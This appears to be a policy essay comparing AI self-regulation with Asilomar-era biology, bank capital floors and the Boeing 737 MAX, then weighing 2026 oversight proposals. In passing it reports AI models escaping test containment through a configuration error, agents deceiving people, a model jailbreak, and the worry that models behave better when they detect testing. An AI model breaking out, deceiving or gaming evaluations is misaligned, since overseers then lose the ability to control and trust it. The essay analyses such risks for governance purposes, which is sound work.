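The biologists at Asilomar wanted to protect their freedom to do research. *Trust in Science* quotes Paul Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, agrees that they accepted their own rules because they expected federal ones to be harsher. AI developers may have a similar motive. When several of their leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) listed the suspicions this raised, including that they wanted to prevent outside regulation, save money on a costly race or create a "cosy cartel".

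Far more money is at stake in AI now than in genetic engineering in 1975. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, Oh argues that genetic engineering had little commercial value then, so goodwill could achieve more than it can among AI companies today. This is mostly right, but some scientists' employers already hoped to profit. Cobb writes that a few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If the news had come out, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

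Still, few biologists then depended on selling products for a living. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and investors, not just the months of research that biologists lost.

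The biologists also depended on the NIH for grants, but AI developers have no common funder. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats computing power as the best point of control over AI systems that do research, because people can easily copy algorithms and data but not hardware. Companies that supply chips or rent out data centres could in principle cut off a careless developer. However, they would lose a sale each time, whereas the NIH lost nothing by refusing a grant.

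### Testing and containing the danger

At Asilomar, James Watson interrupted to say that nobody could measure the risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes a similar problem in AI. Nuclear regulators can quantify the limited set of events that would damage a reactor core, but AI developers have no record of models helping to cause a weapons disaster. They may not get good answers about the risk until dangerous models exist.

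Biologists learned a lot from fairly simple experiments, such as feeding K-12 to volunteers and testing whether altered bacteria infected mice. Developers can run some simple tests too, including simulated break-ins. But the 1977 findings about K-12 still applied in 1981 because laboratories were using the same strain, whereas developers may learn little about a new AI model from findings about its predecessor. If a trial takes four months and the company replaces the model after six, the result is directly useful for only two months. A bacterium also can't recognise that it is in an experiment and behave better, as METR fears a model might.

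Containment was easier to inspect in biology. Inspectors could check the airflow in a P3 laboratory, and researchers could measure how often a weakened strain survived. Inspectors could similarly check whether a group of computers has a route to the internet, but an AI model, unlike bacteria, can search for mistakes in the barriers around it. The OpenAI model that got online in September 2026 exploited a configuration error, so an AI inspection has to include determined attempts to break out as well as a checklist.

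It was also easier to control who had dangerous biological material. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how Andrew Lewis, an NIH scientist, had made hybrids of a monkey virus and a human virus. In 1972 he wanted to send samples only to laboratories that understood the risks and had adequate ventilation and containment, and his superiors agreed. Lewis could set these conditions because other scientists had to ask him for samples. Once a developer or a thief has put model weights online, people can download them without asking the developer.

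That difference is smaller once an organism has escaped. Sydney Brenner warned before Asilomar that accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

### How many had to comply

Frontier AI should be easier to oversee than recombinant DNA research in one respect, because fewer organisations are involved. Thousands of laboratories were using recombinant DNA by 1983, while METR's survey found twelve companies with published frontier safety frameworks. But the laboratories shared methods and published results. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* notes that OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Biologists also had international bodies they trusted. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines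 in both the United States and Europe. American and Chinese AI developers have no comparable body.

Even the biologists did not get everyone to comply. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. The American rules were still worth having because they addressed accidents in American laboratories, which could happen whatever the Soviet Union did. Some AI risks are similar. If a developer's model might break out of a test, isolating it helps whether or not rivals isolate theirs. The argument that caution is pointless unless everyone joins in is stronger for dangers that any developer's model could cause, such as helping terrorists make weapons.

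Biologists have managed a more recent pause as well. In December 2024 researchers urged their colleagues never to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, because immune systems and antibiotics might not work against them. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* says that this moratorium has held because of five conditions:

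- The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the work.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No country had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

Frontier AI probably meets only the third of the five conditions. But recombinant DNA didn't meet all five either, since Watson and others doubted the danger and two universities were seeking a patent. The pause on recombinant DNA research was easier to accept because it was temporary. A short AI pause might likewise need less agreement than a permanent ban.

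### Do self-set rules loosen over time?

*Scientific slop* claims that biologists abandoned most of the Asilomar restrictions within a decade as competitive pressure grew. The timing is right, but the explanation leaves out most of the evidence about K-12. The main rule changes in both fields had several kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Biology, loosened | Biology, tightened | AI, loosened | AI, tightened |
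|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence or experience | NIH levels, 1978–1981; gene therapy review, 2016 and 2019 | Bird flu rule extended to H7N9, 2013 | OpenAI's testing interval, 2025 | Google DeepMind's level for manipulation, 2025 |
| Accident or breach | None | Gene therapy review after a death in 1999; pathogen funding pause, 2014 | None | OpenAI's monitoring and isolation of training, 2026 |
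| Competition | Possibly some American and British levels around 1980 | None | OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025; Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2026 | None |
| Politics or public controversy | None | Cambridge ordinance, 1977; bird flu moratorium, 2012; federal funding ban, 2026 | Anthropic's commitment to pause, in part | None |

In the cases compared here, accidents led only to tighter rules and competition only to looser ones. But the sample is small, and the triggers were identified partly from the decision-makers' own explanations, which may understate the role of competition. Several changes to AI rules also fit none of the trigger categories, such as OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a risk.

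Self-set rules do not always loosen. The NIH Guidelines of 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, though later revisions relaxed the Guidelines. Of the ten AI framework changes from April 2025 to July 2026 described earlier, five loosened a rule, four tightened one and one redefined a threshold. But all three companies weakened the rules most likely to interrupt training. Most of the additions were reports, warning levels and safeguards, which burden a company less than stopping training.

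The reasons for loosening also differed. Biologists lowered containment mainly because they found the danger was smaller than they had feared. None of the five AI changes was based on such a finding. When OpenAI dropped the testing interval, it had new evidence about how models improve, but that evidence did not show the models were safer.

### Is it harmless to start strict?

Biologists set high containment levels in 1976, expecting to lower them later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that careful controls need not hold back progress, because decades of valuable research followed without a documented public health incident. That record suggests the controls did little lasting damage to research. It is weaker evidence that they prevented harm, since *E. coli* K-12 turned out to be safe for most experiments.

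The early rules delayed some research, but most researchers could wait or do other work. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston helped make the modern biotechnology industry possible. Companies may have valued settled rules, but Boston also had Harvard and MIT, so other cities could not expect the same result from strict rules alone.

Strict rules did little harm in biology because the hazard stayed much the same while scientists studied it, their tests could show when a containment level was too high, and waiting did not ruin anyone. The NIH also eventually created a procedure for lowering the levels. Without such a procedure, restrictions are not automatically relaxed. Some pathogen research, for example, has been on hold since May 2025.

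AI meets these conditions only in part. Developers can easily change their own rules, but by the time they have shown that one model is safe, they may be training a much more capable one. A company that halts for a long time could also lose its competitive position. However, a developer can use safeguards such as isolating training computers and monitoring what models do while work continues, and drop them later if they prove unnecessary. Monitoring requires extra computation, but a developer can recover from that expense. Starting strict is therefore a good policy for safeguards like these, but a long halt by one company is harder to justify.

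Karnofsky recommends almost the opposite of the biologists' approach. He wants developers to publish rough commitments early and improve them quickly, as technology companies do with products, because mature risk management could take decades. This would produce rules sooner, but it depends on developers tightening a rule when they discover a problem, even if competition gives them a reason to loosen it.

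### Asilomar as a model for AI

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes that biologists regulated themselves successfully for four decades. It attributes this to scientists' willingness to pause exciting work and their openness to other disciplines, the media and the public. But it calls that openness "thus far never replicated", which makes Asilomar hard to copy.

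In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers to Asilomar for a conference that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused. The biologists had paused their own work before they met to write rules, whereas the institute published principles first and later asked other people to pause.

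Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, think the original Asilomar model was also flawed, because it let the people developing a technology decide which dangers counted and left the public and regulators to react. They point out that several organisers of the 1975 meeting returned for a follow-up in 2000, where participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Both problems are at least as serious in AI. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, likewise sees Asilomar's main legacy as its approach to self-regulation, more than its particular rules.

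The critics are right about who took part. The Cambridge board let the research proceed, and containment levels kept falling after non-scientists joined the RAC. The critics' argument would be stronger if including outsiders had made rules unworkable or stopped useful research, because democracy and expertise would then have conflicted. AI developers could probably include more outsiders without giving up technical advice.

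About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, where participants had one main question and could settle it with a vote. The 2025 attendees discussed several subjects, including AI's role in biotechnology, and did not try to agree on one set of rules. They published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about 10 per cent of attendees. One invited participant, writing for the campaign site GMWatch, complained that most of those present still worked in biotechnology.

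Cobb, who also attended, concluded that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, and that for AI it was already too late to do much. The pauses of 2026 suggest he was too pessimistic, since companies did delay valuable work. But the companies chose most of those pauses themselves, so his worry about commercial interests still largely applies.

### Banks that measured their own risk

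Bank regulators have dealt with a similar conflict of interest. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Riskier loans require more capital. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, agreed to let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, if their supervisors approved. A bank with a lower estimate could lend more with the same capital, so it had a reason to prefer models that made its loans look safe.

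In 2013 the committee compared how 32 banks rated the same borrowers. For a few outliers, the differences were large enough to move a 10 per cent capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. In 2017 it adopted an "output floor". A bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the regulators' standard method.

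Suppose the standard method gives two banks €60 billion of risk-weighted assets each. The floor is then 0.725 × €60 billion, or €43.5 billion. With a basic capital requirement of 8 per cent, the banks would need:

| | Bank's own estimate | Figure it must use | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a low estimate | €30 billion | €43.5 billion | €3.48 billion |
| Bank with a higher estimate | €50 billion | €50 billion | €4 billion |

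Without the floor, the bank with the low estimate would need only €2.4 billion. The floor limits what the bank gains from an optimistic model, without requiring the regulator to prove the model wrong.

An AI regulator could borrow this idea. If its standard rule required 40 days of isolated testing for a certain kind of model, a developer with a good safety case could shorten the period, but never below 29 days (72.5 per cent of the standard). Choosing the standard would be difficult. Bank regulators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones every year, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Some safeguards, such as disconnecting a computer from the internet, also can't be scaled down.

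The European Union began phasing in the floor only in 2025 and will not raise it to 72.5 per cent until 2030, 17 years after the committee's comparison.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Homeland Security Newswire cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, because Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus. But Boeing had an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set the safety rules and certified the aircraft. The law let the FAA authorise Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf, and by late 2016 it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to them.

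The MAX had new software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first designed the software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far, still relying on one sensor at a time. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed. Faulty sensor readings activated the software before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

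Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It kept delegation but made the FAA approve the individual employees who do this work and assign its own safety advisers to them. Before delegating certain safety findings, the FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors who interfere with the approved employees can be penalised.

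The case shows that outside approval can fail when the regulator depends on the company for facts and the company changes the design after the regulator has formed its view. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake if a developer gave a model new tools after the assessment. Evaluators embedded in a company need access on their first day and a right to be told about such changes.

The 737 MAX case does not show that delegating safety checks to manufacturers always fails. American passenger airlines went more than nine years without a fatal crash before April 2018, while manufacturers did much of the checking. Aviation also had detailed standards, experienced investigators and a regulator that could ground every MAX in the country, as the FAA did for 20 months. METR and Apollo Research can publish a warning about an AI model, but they issue no certificate that they could withdraw.

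## What are the arguments for leaving thresholds to developers or giving them to outside bodies?

Developers know their models best and can change a rule quickly, but they lose money when a rule stops them. Outside bodies don't have that conflict of interest, though they have fewer experts and may act in secret or for political reasons. Most current proposals therefore divide four jobs: writing the limit, measuring the model, deciding what follows and enforcing the decision. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted some binding rules, while President Trump had dismissed the industry's calls for regulation.

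### The case for developers

The people who train a model have its test results, its training data and the computers needed to study it. A new regulator would struggle to match developers' computing power and expertise. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

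Outsiders can still learn a lot once a developer gives them access. METR, for example, found faults in Anthropic's staff survey that the company had not corrected. Defenders of self-regulation can reply that METR relied on Anthropic for much of its evidence, and that few evaluators are as skilled. Regulators therefore need developers' help to evaluate a model, but knowing how a model works gives a developer no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept.

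Developers can also revise a rule within weeks, while Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. But a company can loosen a rule as fast as it can tighten one, and all three leading developers have loosened theirs. A defender of self-regulation might answer that a company can still undo a mistake sooner than a legislature can. Regulators can also move quickly, however. The NIH amended its Guidelines about every three months once it had a procedure for doing so.

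Karnofsky wants developers to release rough rules early and improve them over time, as they do with their products. He rejects both halting AI until risk management matures and leaving AI unregulated until then. He would judge early commitments less by their rigour than by how often companies revise them and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

Karnofsky's comparison with software products has a weakness. A company soon hears from customers when a product fails, but a threshold that is too high may cause no visible trouble until there is an accident. His supporters can fairly reply that OpenAI learned from its failures in 2026 and added monitoring and isolation, though part of the lesson came from a break-in at another company. Learning from failures works best when the first ones are small.

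Thresholds written into law can become outdated as technology changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise SB 1047, the Californian bill vetoed in 2024, for applying to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As computing became cheaper, that test would have covered many models far behind the frontier. Legislators added a requirement that the model cost at least $100 million. But if the price of computing halved every two years, a $100 million run would cost $12.5 million six years later, so a fixed cost threshold could exclude dangerous models. A model's abilities also depend increasingly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, which neither test measures.

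Lawmakers could let a regulator update the measure, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to be difficult too. Their criticism is a good reason to keep fixed numbers out of statutes, but a weaker one for letting developers set the numbers, because developers face the same measurement problems.

### The case for outside bodies

A developer that tests its own model benefits from finding it safe enough to continue. Hatheway objects that the public is relying on the discretion of a few executives, whereas drug companies must follow FDA rules when they run trials. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that relying on voluntary commitments is "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That is an exaggeration, because banks and aircraft makers assess some of their own risks, though their regulators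 can reject the results.

The American government may not have the staff to do the same for AI. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. Officials had hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to head CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, then fired him within days. But the shortage is partly a political choice, and Congress could reduce it by giving CAISI more money and protecting its staff.

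Competition also gives careful developers a reason to ask for outside rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI leaders that progress may soon need to slow but that no company can afford to slow alone. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has one rival and values the possible outcomes like this:

| Larkfield's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
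|---|---|---|
| Larkfield pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Larkfield continues | 4 | 1 |

Larkfield gains one point by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival has the same payoffs, both continue and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had paused. A regulator that fined each developer 2 points for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both.

The real incentives are less rigid, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work on their own in 2026. A national regulator also cannot fine a foreign rival. Trump emphasizes this objection, describing AI as a race with China in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins." The objection is a serious argument against a long national halt, but a weaker one against rules on isolating models, because those rules help regardless of what China does.

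The people who bear the risk have little say in where thresholds are set. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In polling cited by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. This suggests that developers accept risks on behalf of people who would choose more caution, though a poll can't establish where a threshold should be.

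The public may have no say even if a government sets the thresholds. The largest developers can afford lobbyists and lawyers, so they may shape the rules to suit themselves. Officials may also favour some companies or punish others. Ball argued that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved for release. He also feared that limiting the best models to a few approved users would give more power to groups that were already powerful, including the government.

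These dangers are a good argument for requiring published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal. They are a less clear argument for self-regulation, because leaving thresholds to developers also puts a lot of power in very few hands. Ball himself accepts that the risks are serious and that the government needs to act.

### Four designs between the two

Several proposals try to use developers' knowledge without letting them control every decision.

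| Design | Job that moves outside | Access and staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating large developers as companies | None automatically; any of the four if the law says so | Company accounts and internal procedures; supervisors who understand AI research |
| Licensed private evaluators | Measuring, with enforcement by a regulator or court | Unreleased models and internal records; technical testers, and officials to supervise them |
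| Approval of training runs | Deciding whether a run may start, and enforcing the answer | Training plans and data-centre records; reviewers and inspectors |
| Coordinated pausing | Deciding when to pause; measuring too, if developers share an auditor | Comparable test results from every participant; staff to check that all of them stop |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers based on their annual spending on AI research or computing, regardless of the size of any one model. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly. A regulator could then examine activities that model tests don't cover, such as how a company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders.

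The proposal addresses which developers to regulate but leaves open what to require of them. A regulated developer could still set its own thresholds, measure whether it had crossed them, and enforce them. The spending test could also miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

The approach fits the Hugging Face incident fairly well. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools, and a regulator with authority over the whole company could have required it to. But the regulator would have had to think of this before July, and OpenAI itself had not.

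### Licensing private evaluators

Under this design, private organisations do the testing and the government decides which of them are good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls them "independent verification organizations". Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would let a new Commerce Department official license organisations to assess developers' practices and their response to any risks found. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

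Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the bill would let developers pay registered evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. The threat would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or severe injury of more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its creator's control. No other official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

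Even with a ban on payment by result, an evaluator might be lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired again. The government could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators itself or by revoking the licences of those that are too lenient. The draft also sets a high bar for suspension, and it comes from a company the law would regulate.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not have suspended Fable 5 by letter in June. It would have had to show a judge that the reported jailbreak posed an imminent danger on that scale. This would have protected Anthropic from an unexplained order but might have slowed the response to a real emergency. In July, licensed evaluators might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment before its models did. But the break-in is not known to have killed anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage, so a judge might have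 refused to suspend the models even after it happened.

### Permission before training

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes first requiring developers to tell the government about large training runs in advance. Later, they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, for outside assessors to review. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run could then start only if the regulator was satisfied that the risk was low enough.

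To enforce this, Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance and have auditors look for secret runs. An auditor could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with something its owner had not declared. If a secret run were using 5 per cent of the chips that should have been idle, checking 100 of them would have about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one in use. The auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use, so the company could keep its methods private.

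Belfield assumes that frontier runs will stay huge and rare, with each developer doing one or two a year. His plan would work less well if companies spread training across many sites or needed much less computation. OpenAI has already found ways to improve its models without a major new run, so a regulator might have to approve many small changes or risk missing an important one. A regulator who approves a run at the start also can't test the new model yet, so Belfield wants independent tests throughout training.

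In August 2026, this permit system would have given a regulator the final say on when OpenAI could restart its largest reinforcement learning run. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were being tested and a training permit might not cover testing.

Several bills in Congress move in this direction. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would apply to anyone who starts a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Congress Docket reports that the fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day.

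The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would do much more. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also stop development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a way to review models.

Accounts differ on what would happen after that pause. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, and Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, report that development itself would need government authorisation. The difference matters because a regulator that only receives a plan may have no power to reject it. Wilkins adds that the new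 department could define "advanced" AI, adjust the definition over time and inspect developers' data centres. The bill would therefore take all four jobs away from the companies.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. METR found in May that AI agents routinely deceived people on hard tasks, so a court that read the phrase literally might apply it to models already in use. Congress would need to define the phrase much more precisely to avoid that.

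Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring congressional approval for any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and federal approval for high-risk models before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Having politicians vote on individual companies would make political favouritism hard to avoid.

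### Pausing together

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed.

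An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out four ways to organise a pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement on when they would all pause. They might instead hire the same auditor and all pause if any model failed its tests. In the strictest version, the law would require the tests and the pause.

A shared pause removes much of the disadvantage of being careful, but it also means that one developer's false alarm stops every developer. If six developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a round of testing, all six would stop unnecessarily in about a quarter of rounds (1 − 0.95^6). The arrangement could also collapse if one large developer refused to join or if a court found that the agreement broke antitrust law.

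If such an agreement had been in place in August 2026, OpenAI's doubts about Astra could have led to a pause in similar work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Anthropic suggested that its own guardrails made a similar step unnecessary, so the companies might have disagreed about whether the evidence justified stopping everyone.

### Developers and the administration

Anthropic has moved towards outside control while trying to limit it. In June, The Decoder reported that Amodei wanted models to pass technical inspections, as aircraft do, and a government agency to be able to block those that posed unacceptable risks. The company's October draft would instead have a judge make that decision, and only when a disaster was imminent. In between, Anthropic had lost access to its two best models, which may explain why it wants to limit officials' discretion. OpenAI has asked California for mandatory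 monitoring and proposed shared thresholds for the industry.

Trump has been much less willing to accept binding rules. On 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". After the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. His administration has opposed binding rules but kept the freedom to intervene case by case. It suspended Anthropic's models and built a classified test.

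### Congress after the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. 80,000 Hours gives them at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

Democrats also disagree with one another. Casar and Representative Yassamin Ansari want a pause on advanced AI, while Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed supports an independent agency with powers like the FDA's. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, favours enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has also drafted a bill that would let people sue developers for harm their AI systems cause.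 Even some groups that want stricter rules have doubts about the superintelligence ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

Bipartisan bills have a better chance of passing, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also worked on a bill that would make developers take reasonable care to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but most Democrats want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

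Forecasts of federal AI legislation differ widely. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who expects a frontier AI bill to pass in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. National Law Review describes gridlock as a real possibility and predicts that hearings and document requests will come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of finding them. Hearings could reveal how developers applied their own thresholds, but they can't impose one.

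Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks Congress will adopt strong rules over Trump's objections only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He warns that many legislators would then be new to the subject and under pressure from an angry public. He wants experts to draft laws now, while they have time to get the details right.
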